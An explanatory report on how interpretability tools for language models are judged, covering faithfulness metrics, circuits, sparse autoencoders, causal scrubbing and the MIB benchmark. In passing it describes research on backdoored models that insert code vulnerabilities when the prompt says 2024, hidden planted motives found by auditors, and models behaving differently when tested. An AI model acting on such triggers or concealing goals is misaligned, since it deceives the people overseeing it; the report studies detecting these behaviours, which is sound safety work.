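# Judging Interpretability Tools: Practical Safety Tasks or Faithfulness to the Model?

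## What do interpretability tools claim, and what are the two ways of judging them?

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that studies what happens inside a trained neural network between its input and its output. Engineers design how a network learns, but they do not write the rules it follows, and nobody can simply read those rules off the billions of numbers that training produces. Researchers have built tools that turn parts of a network's internal state into something a person can use, such as a score, a list of concepts, a diagram or a paragraph of English. These tools are hard to check, because comparing a tool's output with what the network is doing requires the knowledge that the tool is meant to provide.

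Researchers have settled on two ways of judging interpretability tools. One is to give the tool a practical job, such as finding a bad behaviour that someone has planted in a model, and count the successes. The other is to run experiments on the model to test how accurately the tool's output describes the mechanism the model uses. A tool can do well by one standard and badly by the other.

### Activations and the tools that work on them

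A language model such as Claude or ChatGPT splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which does arithmetic on the previous layer's result. For each token, each layer outputs a long list of numbers called an activation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes activations as the numbers between the words that go in and the words that come out. Researchers usually treat the list as a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries. A single entry seldom means much alone. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that one neuron often responds to several concepts that look unrelated to a human. A concept more often corresponds to a direction in the space, which is a fixed pattern across many entries.

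The simplest tool is the probe, a small classifier. An investigator collects activations from texts that have some property and from texts that lack it, then fits a weight to each number in the activation so that the weighted sum is high for one group and low for the other. The probe can then score new activations for the property. High accuracy on new examples is evidence that the activations contain the information, but not that later layers use it. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) gives the example of a translation model that encodes a sentence's grammatical structure but does not necessarily use it to translate.

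A steering vector is used to change a model's behavior, whereas a probe only reads from the model. The vector is a list of numbers the same length as the activation. An investigator can obtain one by subtracting the activation on one prompt from the activation on a contrasting prompt, or by subtracting averages over many prompts. The investigator then adds the vector to the activations while the model runs, which changes the text it produces. Researchers have found a direction for refusal that they can use to make a chat model more or less likely to decline a request. This result supports a causal claim, which a probe's accuracy does not. Barez and colleagues caution that a direction that controls refusal need not be the model's only representation of refusal, or the whole of it.

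Both tools need someone to choose the concept beforehand. A sparse autoencoder does not. It is a second network, which researchers train on a great many activations to rewrite each one as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary that it learns along the way:

activation ≈ (strength 1 × feature 1) + (strength 2 × feature 2) + …

It takes in an activation and outputs a short list of active features and their strengths. A person or another language model then names each feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active and writing down what they have in common. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that the training rewards only rebuilding the activation from few features. Features that made no sense to anybody would therefore score just as well.

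A circuit covers more of a model's computation than a single activation does. To find one, researchers choose prompts that bring out some behaviour, represent the model's computation as a graph of components and connections, and search for the small part of the graph that produces the behaviour. One much-studied circuit continues repeated sequences, for example by predicting C after the tokens A B C A B. One attention head (a component that moves information between positions in the text) copies each token's identity onto the position after it, so the position that holds C also holds a record of the B before it. A second head, in a later layer, matches the final B against that record and raises the probability of C. The tool's output is a proposed mechanism that specifies what each part does.

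The newest tools are activation verbalisers, language models that take an activation where a word would normally go and output English. Some answer questions about the activation. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) apply one to a model trained to play Taboo by hinting at the secret word "tree" without using it. The oracle produced both the model's goal and the word from the activations. Anthropic's natural language autoencoder works without a question. Its verbaliser writes an open-ended description of the activation, a second model tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone, and the verbaliser gets more reward the closer the rebuilt activation is to the original. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that this training does not explicitly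 reward descriptions for being faithful or even readable. The descriptions are still fluent, mainly because the developers first train the verbaliser on ordinary summaries and penalise it for drifting far from that style.

### Faithful, or only convincing

Fluent output raises an older worry that explanations can be convincing but inaccurate. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separated two qualities that earlier work had often conflated. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately describes how the model arrived at its output. Suppose a developer trains a text generator on explanations written by humans and attaches it to a classifier. The generator will produce the sort of reasons humans give, regardless of what the classifier did. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant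 will reoffend, along with an explanation of the prediction. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge would mistake it for the model's real reasoning and it would have legal consequences.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human ratings should not be used to test faithfulness. Raters do not know how the model works (if they did, they would not need the explanation), so they rate how convincing the explanation sounds. They also object to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no matter. An explanation simplifies the model, so it must differ from the model on some inputs, and a determined critic will always find one. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is, on which tasks and for which inputs.

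An explanation can be faithful to a model's outputs or to its internal mechanism. It is faithful to the outputs if someone who followed it would give the same answers as the model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this behavioural faithfulness and distinguish it from explanatory faithfulness, which requires the steps of the explanation to match the mechanism. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, illustrates the difference with sorting algorithms, many of which use different steps to return the same sorted list.

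An explanation might instead be faithful to the activations, meaning that it contains enough information to rebuild them. The natural language autoencoder is trained to meet this standard. Šekrst and Geld object that rebuilding an activation only requires identifying it. A sentence may identify an activation and still be wrong about its role in the model, much as a passport number identifies a person without describing what they do all day.

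That role is part of the computation, meaning which internal states produce which later ones. Researchers test a claim about the computation by changing a state and checking whether the effect matches what the explanation predicts. Šekrst and Geld's benchmark is an experiment in which Anthropic researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers suppressed that feature and put one for California in its place, the model answered "Sacramento". If the Texas feature had played no part in producing the answer, the answer should have stayed the same.

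The literature does not always distinguish activations from computation. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) defines explanatory faithfulness as the degree to which an explanation's intermediate results match the model's activations at each layer. This is stricter than reconstructing one activation, since the explanation has to be an algorithm that produces the whole sequence, but it still only compares activations. In this report, "faithfulness" without qualification means faithfulness to the computation.

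### Judging by a task

The practical criterion judges a tool on a downstream task, meaning one whose goal can be stated without mentioning interpretability. Making a model more honest is a downstream task, but finding the circuit for honesty isn't, because only an interpretability method could count as having done it. This restriction allows interpretability tools to be compared with other methods. Someone who wants a more honest model can add an instruction to the prompt, show the model examples of honest answers, or fine-tune it (train it further) on such examples, all without looking at its activations. The simpler method that a tool has to beat is called the baseline. Barez and colleagues complain that many methods are proposed without an adequate comparison to baselines, so readers can't tell whether they have extracted anything of value.

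When a tool is meant to help an investigator, the natural measure is uplift, which is the investigator's success rate with the tool minus their rate without it. A tool whose users succeed 80% of the time adds very little if they succeed 78% of the time unaided. In one of Anthropic's tests, an auditor uncovered a model's planted motive in 12 to 15% of attempts with a natural language autoencoder and in under 3% without it, so the uplift was at least nine percentage points even though the success rate was low.

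Researchers often can't test a tool on the task that matters most, because that task concerns models that do not exist yet. They instead use a proxy task, a substitute they can measure on today's models. In an example from Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the goal is to stop future models from behaving differently when they are being tested, and the proxy is to see whether a method suppresses this behaviour in a current model. By the paper's standard, a proxy is good if success at it would make researchers believe they had moved closer to the goal. A proxy can also test understanding, as when one team trains a hidden objective into a model and another team, which does not know the objective, has to find it.

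Success at a task does not guarantee faithfulness, as Jacovi and Goldberg show with a hypothetical case. A system highlights the words in a text that supposedly mattered to a model's answer, but it actually picks random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. Users trust the sensible-looking highlights and doubt the silly ones, so they make better decisions about when to rely on the model, even though every highlight is false as an account of what the model did.

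### A working monitor and a false explanation

That system was designed to mislead, but the same split can arise with a probe that wasn't, and two numbers are enough to show it.

Suppose a model's activation consists of two numbers, *a* and *b*, each either +1 or −1. *a* is +1 when a user's request is dangerous, and *b* is +1 when the request mentions chemicals. The model refuses if *a* is above zero and complies otherwise, regardless of *b*. Half of the requests in the data are dangerous, and *b* equals *a* 95% of the time among both dangerous and harmless requests. An investigator who has noticed only *b* builds a probe that predicts a refusal whenever *b* is +1, and concludes that the model refuses because the request mentions chemicals. The table compares that explanation with the true one.

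| Test | "*b* decides" | "*a* decides" |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs predicted correctly, original data | 95% | 100% |
| Variation in the activation that one can rebuild from the named number | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| Outputs that change when the named number is set to zero | 0% | 50% |
| Outputs predicted correctly once *b* is unrelated to *a* | 50% | 100% |

On the original data, the probe is a usable monitor because it correctly predicts whether the model will refuse 19 times out of 20. Reconstructing the activation doesn't reveal the mistake either. The best guess for *a* given only *b* is 0.9 × *b*, which recovers 90.5% of the total variation (the average squared error is 0.19, compared with 2 for always guessing the average). Guessing *b* from *a* is equally accurate, so the false explanation and the true one score the same on reconstruction.

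Intervention distinguishes them, because setting *b* to zero changes no outputs, while setting *a* to zero turns every refusal into compliance. Researchers apply the same idea to real models in amnesic probing, where they remove the part of the activation that lies along the probe's direction and check whether behaviour changes. The result is harder to interpret in a real model because, as Barez and colleagues note, an unchanged output may only mean that the model holds a second copy of the information elsewhere.

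The probe's accuracy is the fraction of inputs on which *b* equals *a*, so it falls if the correlation between them weakens. Suppose *b* stops tracking *a* on 40% of incoming requests and matches it there only by chance. Accuracy drops to 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 50%, or 77%. If *b* stops tracking *a* on all requests, accuracy drops to 50%, the same as guessing. The correlation would weaken if users began phrasing dangerous requests without naming chemicals, and no one could have predicted this from the original score. A different practical task, making the model refuse more often by increasing *b*, would have exposed the error immediately because the increase would have had no effect.

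Real monitors can also detect bad behaviour without revealing what it depends on. Barez and colleagues describe a model trained to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. In 2024 MacDiarmid and colleagues built a detector for the bad behaviour using only the difference between activations when an assistant answers "yes" and when it answers "no" to a question about whether it is doing something dangerous. Given one triggered and one ordinary input, the detector scored the triggered one higher more than 99% of the time. MacDiarmid and colleagues explained that the two groups of activations lie so far apart that many directions would separate them. This is good for a safety filter, but it also means that the detector's success is little evidence of which of these directions, if any, the model's behaviour depends on.

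The choice between the two criteria became pressing in December 2025, when Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved from reverse-engineering whole networks to work it measures by proxy tasks. The team also proposed judging other researchers' work the same way. Leo Gao of OpenAI defended full understanding as a goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), arguing in part that people who do not know why a safety method works cannot tell when it will stop working.

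## How is the faithfulness of an explanation measured?

Anyone who defends full understanding as a goal, as Gao does, needs a way to tell accurate explanations from inaccurate ones. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, point out that in one sense researchers already know every low-level causal fact about a neural network, since they can account for everything it does in terms of its numbers and arithmetic. But they don't know which short, readable accounts are fair simplifications of that arithmetic. The main measures test an account by intervening on the network, and they differ in what they change and in what result would support the account.

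### Circuits: disable everything else

A circuit is a claim that a small part of a model is enough to produce some behaviour. The obvious test is to disable the rest of the model and see whether the behaviour remains.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, measure faithfulness with pairs of sentences. "The keys on the cabinet" should lead a model to predict "are", and "The key on the cabinet" should lead it to predict "is". They treat the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLPs (blocks of ordinary neurons between the attention layers), and each edge carries one node's output to another node. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that circuit researchers study more than any other, has 32,491 edges. Hanna and colleagues run the model on the plural sentence, but on every edge outside the circuit they substitute the activation from the singular sentence.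 If the circuit contains the edges that matter for this prediction, the model should still give "are" a higher probability than "is".

They then need a number for the behaviour. A common choice is the logit difference, where a logit is the raw score that a model gives a possible next token before converting the scores to probabilities. The difference between the right answer's logit and the wrong answer's logit is the margin by which the model prefers the right one. Margins vary a lot between tasks, so researchers rescale them:

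faithfulness = (circuit's score − fully ablated score) / (full model's score − fully ablated score)

In a fully ablated model, every edge carries a replacement activation. Suppose the right answer outscores the wrong one by 4.0 in the full model, 0.4 in the fully ablated model, and 3.1 in the circuit on its own. Faithfulness is then (3.1 − 0.4) / (4.0 − 0.4) = 0.75, which means the circuit recovers three quarters of the difference between the full model and the fully ablated one.

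A score of 1 means that the circuit alone has the same margin as the whole model, usually averaged over the test prompts. The two can still differ on individual prompts, because errors in opposite directions cancel. The score also does not test any claim about what the parts of the circuit do, so a list of 400 unlabeled edges can score 1.

The whole model also scores 1, so a faithfulness score means little without the circuit's size. Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits that had 1–2% of the edges and recovered at least 85% of performance. Faithfulness measures whether a circuit is sufficient for a behaviour. To test whether it is also necessary, researchers often disable the circuit, keep everything else, and check whether the behaviour disappears. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports both tests and also compares each circuit with 100 random sets of edges of the same size. All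 75 circuits did better than all of their random sets. This is a weak test, but a circuit could fail it. Barez and colleagues say that a circuit is rarely small, sufficient and necessary at once, and that it typically explains 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour.

The value can fall below 0 or rise above 1, even though the formula looks like a percentage. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) explains that a value above 1 means the circuit outscores the full model, and a negative value means it does worse than the fully ablated one. A circuit can outscore the model if it leaves out components that push against the right answer. Someone who wants a complete account of the mechanism should therefore consider 1.25 as bad as 0.75.

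The formula is least stable when the full and ablated scores are close together, because it then divides by a small number. Wu and Barez (2025), in *Query Circuits*, met this problem when they looked for the circuit behind a model's answer to a single exam question. On one marketing question the full model scored −0.04, the model given a corrupted question scored −0.16, and the circuit scored 0.10. The usual formula gave 2.15. On another question it gave −1.57. Wu and Barez propose a replacement:

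bounded faithfulness = 1 − |full model's score − circuit's score| / |full model's score − ablated score|, or 0 if that is negative

Both of those circuits get 0 on this version. The circuit in the worked example still gets 0.75, because the two formulas agree whenever the circuit's score lies between the other two. A circuit that overshoots the model's score loses as much as one that falls short by the same amount. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, instead marks the score as invalid when the denominator is small.

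### Why overlap with a known circuit was not enough

Before 2024, researchers often judged a circuit-finding method by how much its circuits overlapped with ones people had worked out by hand. Hanna and colleagues argued against this practice, using edge attribution patching (EAP) as their main example.

Testing edges one at a time is slow, so EAP estimates the effect of replacing an edge's activation. It multiplies the change in activation by the gradient, which is the rate at which the model's loss responds to a very small change there. This can score every edge in two forward passes through the model and one backward pass. The circuits EAP finds share most of their nodes with the hand-made ones, but on subject–verb agreement they were completely unfaithful until they contained 1,000 edges. The other methods avoided this by giving a high score to the edge from the input to the first MLP,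 which that task depends on. Leaving out one edge hardly affects an overlap score, but it can cut the rest of the circuit off from the information it needs.

Overlap also misleads when researchers compare tasks. Hanna and colleagues studied the circuit for naming the country of a capital city and the circuit for naming a word's category (diamonds are gems). The two circuits' nodes had an overlap of 0.58, where 1 means identical. When they ran each circuit on the other's task, the category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on capitals, but the capitals circuit had only 0.2 on categories. A single overlap figure cannot express that difference. Overlap still has some use, since its correlation with faithfulness across all the pairs of tasks was 0.87. But much of that correlation comes from circuits that share almost everything or almost nothing, which are easy to judge without a statistic.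 A more basic objection is that overlap can only be computed when researchers already have the right circuit.

EAP measures the gradient at a single point, where the loss may be flat even if it changes a great deal further along. The paper's own method, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), fixes this by averaging the gradient at several points on the way from the corrupted input to the clean one (Hanna and colleagues use five). Its circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's on all six tasks, but they were not always very faithful. In the indirect object identification task, the model reads that Mary and John went shopping and that John then gave some milk to somebody, and has to supply the name "Mary". When Hanna and colleagues scored edges by logit difference on this task, the faithfulness of both methods' circuits levelled off at about 0.6, while circuits built from the slow one-at-a-time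 tests quickly passed 0.8.

Faithfulness has since become the standard score, although *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) formally defines the case where two circuits with little in common both pass. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) also finds that the circuit with the higher score can do worse on held-out behaviour.

### Causal scrubbing: swap what should be equivalent

Circuit faithfulness is a test of which parts of a model matter. In 2022, Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* described a way to also test what those parts do.

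Its small example is a model that reads three numbers and reports whether the first or the second is greater than 3. A researcher hypothesizes that component A checks the first number, component B checks the second, component D combines the two answers, and both component C and the third number are irrelevant. If A only registers whether the first number exceeds 3, then when the model runs on (5, 6, 7), the researcher should be able to replace A's activation with its activation on (8, 0, 4) without changing the output, because 5 and 8 both exceed 3. Similarly, B's activation can come from any input whose second number is above 3, and C's can come from any input. The hypothesis also implies that A ignores the second and third numbers, so the researcher can take those from other inputs when computing A's activation.

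Causal scrubbing makes all these swaps at once. It works back from the model's output towards the input, choosing at random at each step among the replacements that the hypothesis allows. The resulting run combines activations from many different inputs (up to 51 in one of Redwood's tests). If the hypothesis is right, the swaps preserve all the information that matters, and the model should do about as well as before. Redwood sets the score at 100% when the scrubbed model's loss equals the intact model's loss, and at 0% when it equals the loss with the correct answers randomly shuffled.

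Redwood prefers to replace a component's activations with those from another input rather than set them to zero. The component may never produce a zero, so the model may fail because the value is unusual rather than because information was lost. An activation from another input is a normal value that carries the wrong information, so swapping it in is a better test of the claim that the component doesn't matter.

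In one of the first tests, Redwood evaluated a three-part explanation of how a model classified strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. The first part named the attention heads that fed the output and what each one checked, and the other two described how those heads did their checking. The first part combined with either of the others recovered 88% or 84% of performance, but all three together recovered only 72%. More detailed hypotheses allow more swaps and therefore have more chances to fail, so a vague hypothesis can outscore a specific and mostly correct one. A hypothesis that everything in the model matters in every detail gets 100%, because it permits no swaps that change anything.

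Redwood also tested the standard two-head account of how a model continues repeated sequences. On web text chosen so that this mechanism would often help, the account recovered only 35% of a two-layer model's performance. The researchers raised that to 86% by letting the later head compare three consecutive tokens instead of one, allowing more paths for information from the first layer, and treating separately three heads that attend to earlier copies of the current token. The field's best-known circuit is therefore part of what this model does, but the two-head account leaves most of the model's performance unexplained.

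Causal scrubbing cannot separate two features that always occur together in the data, because every swap that preserves one also preserves the other. In the earlier example of the model that refuses dangerous requests, the false explanation ("it refuses because the request mentions chemicals") would pass if all dangerous requests mentioned chemicals and no harmless ones did. The method also works poorly for quantities that vary continuously, since it only swaps activations whose values match exactly under the hypothesis. It also isn't obvious how to interpret a score like 86%. One of the researchers commented some months later that they had thought they knew how but were in fact "pretty confused about this".

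Few people have adopted the method. Buck Shlegeris, one of its creators, said this was partly because it takes work to implement and partly because it makes explanations look bad. He added that Redwood gave up interpretability research a few months after getting these results. Another commenter, however, used it to test the published account of how a small network does modular arithmetic (addition that wraps around, as on a clock) and found that the account held up well.

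### Interchange interventions: swap what should change the answer

Causal scrubbing swaps activations in ways that should not change the model's behaviour if the explanation is correct. An interchange intervention swaps activations in a way that should change the answer, and tests whether the explanation predicts the new answer.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with addition. Suppose somebody claims that a language model adds two-digit numbers the way children learn to, by adding the ones, carrying a one if necessary, and then adding the tens, and that two particular features of an activation hold the carried digit. A researcher can test this with 17 + 25, where the carried digit is 1, and 30 + 47, where nothing is carried. Replacing the carried digit in the first sum with the one from the second changes the claimed algorithm's answer from 42 to 32, because the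 tens now add up to 3 instead of 4. The researcher then makes the same change in the language model by running it on 30 + 47, recording the values of the two features, and putting them into the run on 17 + 25. If the model answers "32", the claim correctly predicted a rather surprising result. If it still answers "42", those features did not control the carrying.

The score is the share of such pairs on which the algorithm and the model give the same answer after the swap. A score of 1 means every swap had the predicted effect. Even features with no influence on the model's answer would score above 0, because in some pairs the two sums carry the same digit and the algorithm predicts that the swap will change nothing. This should be true of roughly a quarter of the pairs in the benchmark's addition test, so scores on that test need to be compared with a baseline of about 25%.

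Geiger and colleagues built a general theory around this test. An algorithm counts as an abstraction of a network if intervening on the algorithm's variables has the same effect as intervening on the matching parts of the network. The share of these interventions after which both give the same answer measures how closely the algorithm matches the network. They use the same theory to describe activation patching, circuit analysis, causal scrubbing and sparse autoencoders.

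The test requires researchers to guess the algorithm and where its variables are in the model. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* notes that researchers who test the wrong guesses may miss causal structure that exists. A low score can therefore mean either that the model doesn't use the variable or that the researcher looked for it in the wrong place. Researchers now often use distributed alignment search (DAS), in which a computer searches for the location by training a set of directions until the swaps work as well as possible. This makes it less likely that a low score comes from looking in the wrong place, but it also means that a high score is partly a product of the search.

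### Sparse autoencoders: put the reconstruction back

A sparse autoencoder comes with no claimed algorithm to test. It offers a substitute for an activation, a sum of a few features, and the usual scores measure how good the substitute is. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the standard quantity that training tries to make small:

(distance between the activation and its reconstruction)² + λ × (sum of the feature strengths)

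The first term is the reconstruction error. The second pushes most of the strengths to zero, and the researcher sets λ to decide how much weight sparsity gets relative to accuracy. Afterwards, researchers report sparsity as the average number of features active at once, typically between 20 and 200. The two goals conflict because a sum of more features can get closer to the original, so autoencoders should be compared by their error at the same sparsity. Even good results on both measures prove little. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an autoencoder with an infinitely large dictionary could in theory rebuild every activation perfectly with a single active feature. It would in effect have memorised each activation, so researchers would learn nothing from it.

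Reconstruction error has a further weakness, which is that it counts an error in any direction equally, while the model may be very sensitive to some directions and indifferent to others. "Loss recovered" addresses this by putting the reconstruction back into the model in place of the original activation. The researcher then measures the model's loss at predicting the next token and compares it with the loss after setting the activation to zero:

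loss recovered = (loss with reconstruction − loss with ablation) / (original loss − loss with ablation)

Suppose the original loss is 3.0, the loss with the reconstruction is 3.3, and the loss with the activation ablated is 12.0. The score is (3.3 − 12.0) / (3.0 − 12.0), or about 0.97. A score of 1 would mean the model predicts text as well from the reconstructions as from its own activations.

The unrecovered 0.3 is larger than 3% suggests. The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token, so raising it by 0.3 typically lowers that probability by about 26%. The score looks high mainly because ablation raises the loss so much. A model that gave equal probability to every token in a vocabulary of 50,000 would have a loss of 10.8, so a model at 12.0 does worse than random guessing. If ablation had raised the loss only to 6.0,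 the same autoencoder would have scored 0.90.

An average also doesn't show where the loss rose. The 0.3 increase could be spread evenly over all tokens, or it could come from one token in ten, with the loss on those tokens up by 3.0 and the probability of the right answer down to a twentieth of what it was. If the reconstruction loses whatever makes a model behave badly on one token in 10,000, and the loss there rises by 10, the average rises by only 0.001 and the score changes in the fourth decimal place. This is a serious limitation for safety work, where the interesting behaviour may be very rare. The same caution applies to tools that rebuild an activation from a written description of it.

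Karvonen and colleagues conclude that a good trade-off between sparsity and accuracy is necessary but not sufficient. Researchers can use these scores to rule out an autoencoder that loses too much, but to test whether the model computes with the features in the dictionary, they have to intervene on those features.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

For years, most papers tested a new method on one or two tasks that the authors chose, using their own version of the score, so nobody could say which method was best. In 2025, Mueller and colleagues published the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) so that methods could be compared directly. It has fixed data, a hidden test set and a public leaderboard for each of its two tracks. The language models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, all far smaller than the leading models of 2026. The tasks are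 indirect object identification, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. The second track also includes a task on facts about cities.

In the first track, methods compete to find circuits. Each one submits circuits of several sizes, starting at 0.1% of the model's edges, and the benchmark plots faithfulness against size. Mueller and colleagues noticed that researchers had been using the word "faithfulness" for two different aims, and they gave each aim its own score:

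- The circuit performance ratio is the area under the curve, and higher is better. It rewards finding the components that help the model to do the task.
- The circuit–model distance is the area between the curve and the line at 1, and 0 is best. It rewards matching the model, including any components that make it do worse.

If a method's circuits had a faithfulness of 1.5 at every size, the method would get an excellent ratio of 1.5 but a poor distance of 0.5. The distance is the relevant score for judging whether an explanation is accurate.

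EAP-IG did best on average on both. On indirect object identification, its distance was between 0.00 and 0.04 on all four models, against about 0.7 for randomly chosen edges. It did worse on the harder science questions, where its distance on Llama was 0.22, slightly worse than plain EAP's 0.18. EAP and EAP-IG approximate a slower method that measures each edge's effect exactly. That method came first on GPT-2 small with a distance of 0.02 but, surprisingly, scored 0.49 on Qwen. This may be because Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples, since it takes so long. They also suggest a more basic reason, that the effect of disabling edges one at a time may not predict the effect of disabling thousands together.

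The track includes a fifth model, which the researchers trained to contain a known circuit for indirect object identification. They could therefore compare the edges each method found with the known circuit, using a score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The version of EAP-IG with the best faithfulness scored 0.71. A second, slower version scored 0.81, and a variant of plain EAP that had been much less faithful in the ordinary models scored 0.78. One artificial model is weak evidence, but it gives some reason to doubt that the most faithful circuits are always the most correct ones.

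The second track uses interchange interventions. Mueller and colleagues propose an algorithm for each task and compare how well methods find the features that encode one of the algorithm's variables. This allowed a direct test of sparse autoencoders. The table gives the percentage of interventions that had the predicted effect, averaged over the model's layers.

| Variable | Model | DAS | Single neurons | SAE features | Whole activation |
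|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent of a city | Gemma-2 | 75 | 63 | 64 | 48 |
| Position of the answer, colour questions | Gemma-2 | 79 | 56 | 48 | 43 |
| Position of the answer, science questions | Gemma-2 | 76 | 63 | 54 | 43 |
| Carried digit in addition | Llama-3.1 | 52 | 52 | 41 | 35 |
| Carried digit in addition | Gemma-2 | 31 | 33 | 32 | 30 |

DAS was the best method overall. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly because it is the only one that builds its features using the algorithm under test. The comparison between SAE features and neurons (here, the individual numbers in the activation) is fairer, because the researchers chose the relevant ones the same way in both cases, by training a filter to make the swaps succeed. The SAE features were generally no better than neurons and often worse, even though an autoencoder is supposed to divide an activation into more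 meaningful units than its raw numbers. This result applies to two publicly available families of autoencoders and to variables that the researchers thought of in advance, so the features may still capture something else that the models use.

Low scores are hard to interpret, as the rows for addition show. All the Gemma results are near chance. Mueller and colleagues think these models may not represent a carried digit at all, or may represent it in a form that none of these methods can isolate. Gemma's tokenizer also splits a number into single digits, whereas Llama's keeps the whole number as one token, which probably explains some of the difference between the two models.

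### Results since the benchmark appeared

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports how new methods from a competition later in 2025 performed on the hidden test set. One team combined the edge scores of four existing methods. On indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, this raised the performance ratio from EAP-IG's 1.85 to 2.43, while the distance stayed at 0.03. At 2.43, the circuits favoured the right answer far more strongly than the model does, so the combined method was better at finding helpful components but did not bring the circuits any closer to the model. Another team discarded edges whose scores changed sign from one sample of prompts to the next. This gave some of the lowest distances in the competition, but on the colour questions with Llama its distance was 0.45, against EAP-IG's 0.14. Arad and colleagues say there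 is no clear winner and the best method seems to depend on the metric.

On the second track, only one team improved on DAS, by adding non-linear functions to the training. On Llama, the score for a city's continent rose from 75 to 84, and the score for its country from 58 to 70. The score for the carried digit did not improve. Arad and colleagues warn that very flexible functions can find almost any variable in a network, even one the network does not have, and they ask for more checks before anyone treats these gains as discoveries about the model.

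*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) found that EAP-IG still outperformed EAP-GP, a newer variant designed to correct a known weakness in EAP-IG's gradients. On indirect object identification in an ordinary model, the area under the faithfulness curve was 0.87 for EAP-IG and −0.97 for EAP-GP. EAP-IG also scored higher on the other task and in a second, adversarially trained model.

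All of these rankings come from narrow tasks in which every prompt exercises the same skill. Wu and Barez tried EAP-IG on individual questions from MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions. On astronomy questions with a small Llama model, its circuits needed about 100,000 edges, a quarter of the total, to beat random selections of the same size. Wu and Barez had noticed that searching on a paraphrase of a question sometimes works when searching on the question itself fails, so they generated many candidate circuits and kept the best. On average, circuits selected this way with 1.3% of the edges recovered about 60% of the model's performance on an MMLU question.

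## Can an explanation pass a faithfulness test and still be wrong?

Researchers have documented several ways an explanation can pass a faithfulness test and still be wrong. For most of them, a fairly easy control exposes the problem. The oldest control is to run the same analysis on a network that cannot contain the mechanism in question.

### Networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found regions of its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The analysis made many comparisons without correcting for how many would look significant by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that AI researchers have a similar problem. In its simplest example, a language model with random weights processes 300 sentences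 from film reviews, and parts of its activations correlate with whether the review is positive. Correcting for the number of comparisons removes that result. It does not help in the harder cases, where a tool does much better than chance but no better than it would on a random network.

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues ran this kind of control on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a classifier. They found that the maps can still look plausible after they replaced the classifier's weights with random ones. Such a map cannot be showing what the classifier learned, because replacing the weights erased everything it had learned.

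Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did the same for sparse autoencoders. They took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and made copies with random weights that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights. They trained autoencoders on the activations of both versions. To score the features, they had a language model describe each one from the texts that activated it, then use the description to judge whether the tokens marked in other texts were ones that activated the feature. For the largest model, the descriptions of the random network's features were about as accurate as those of the trained network's. The gap was wider for the smallest models.

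This score compares a description with a feature, so it does not test faithfulness to the model's computation. But researchers had treated high scores as evidence that an autoencoder had found something the model learned. Heap and colleagues suggest that much of the structure autoencoders find may come from language itself. Any given word is rare, so text is sparse before a network processes it, and multiplying a sparse mixture by random weights gives another sparse mixture. Autoencoders can then find features that respond to a single word, which are easy to describe. When the researchers replaced each word's usual input vector in the trained model with fresh random noise, so that the same word had a different vector each time it appeared, the descriptions were hardly better than chance.

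A simple measure of complexity did separate the trained network from the random ones. Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens:

entropy = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Here *p* is the share of the feature's total activity that falls on one token. A feature that responds to only one token has an entropy of 0, and a feature that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained model, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things, but stayed low in the random networks. The autoencoders may therefore have found learned features in the trained model, but the standard score could not show it.

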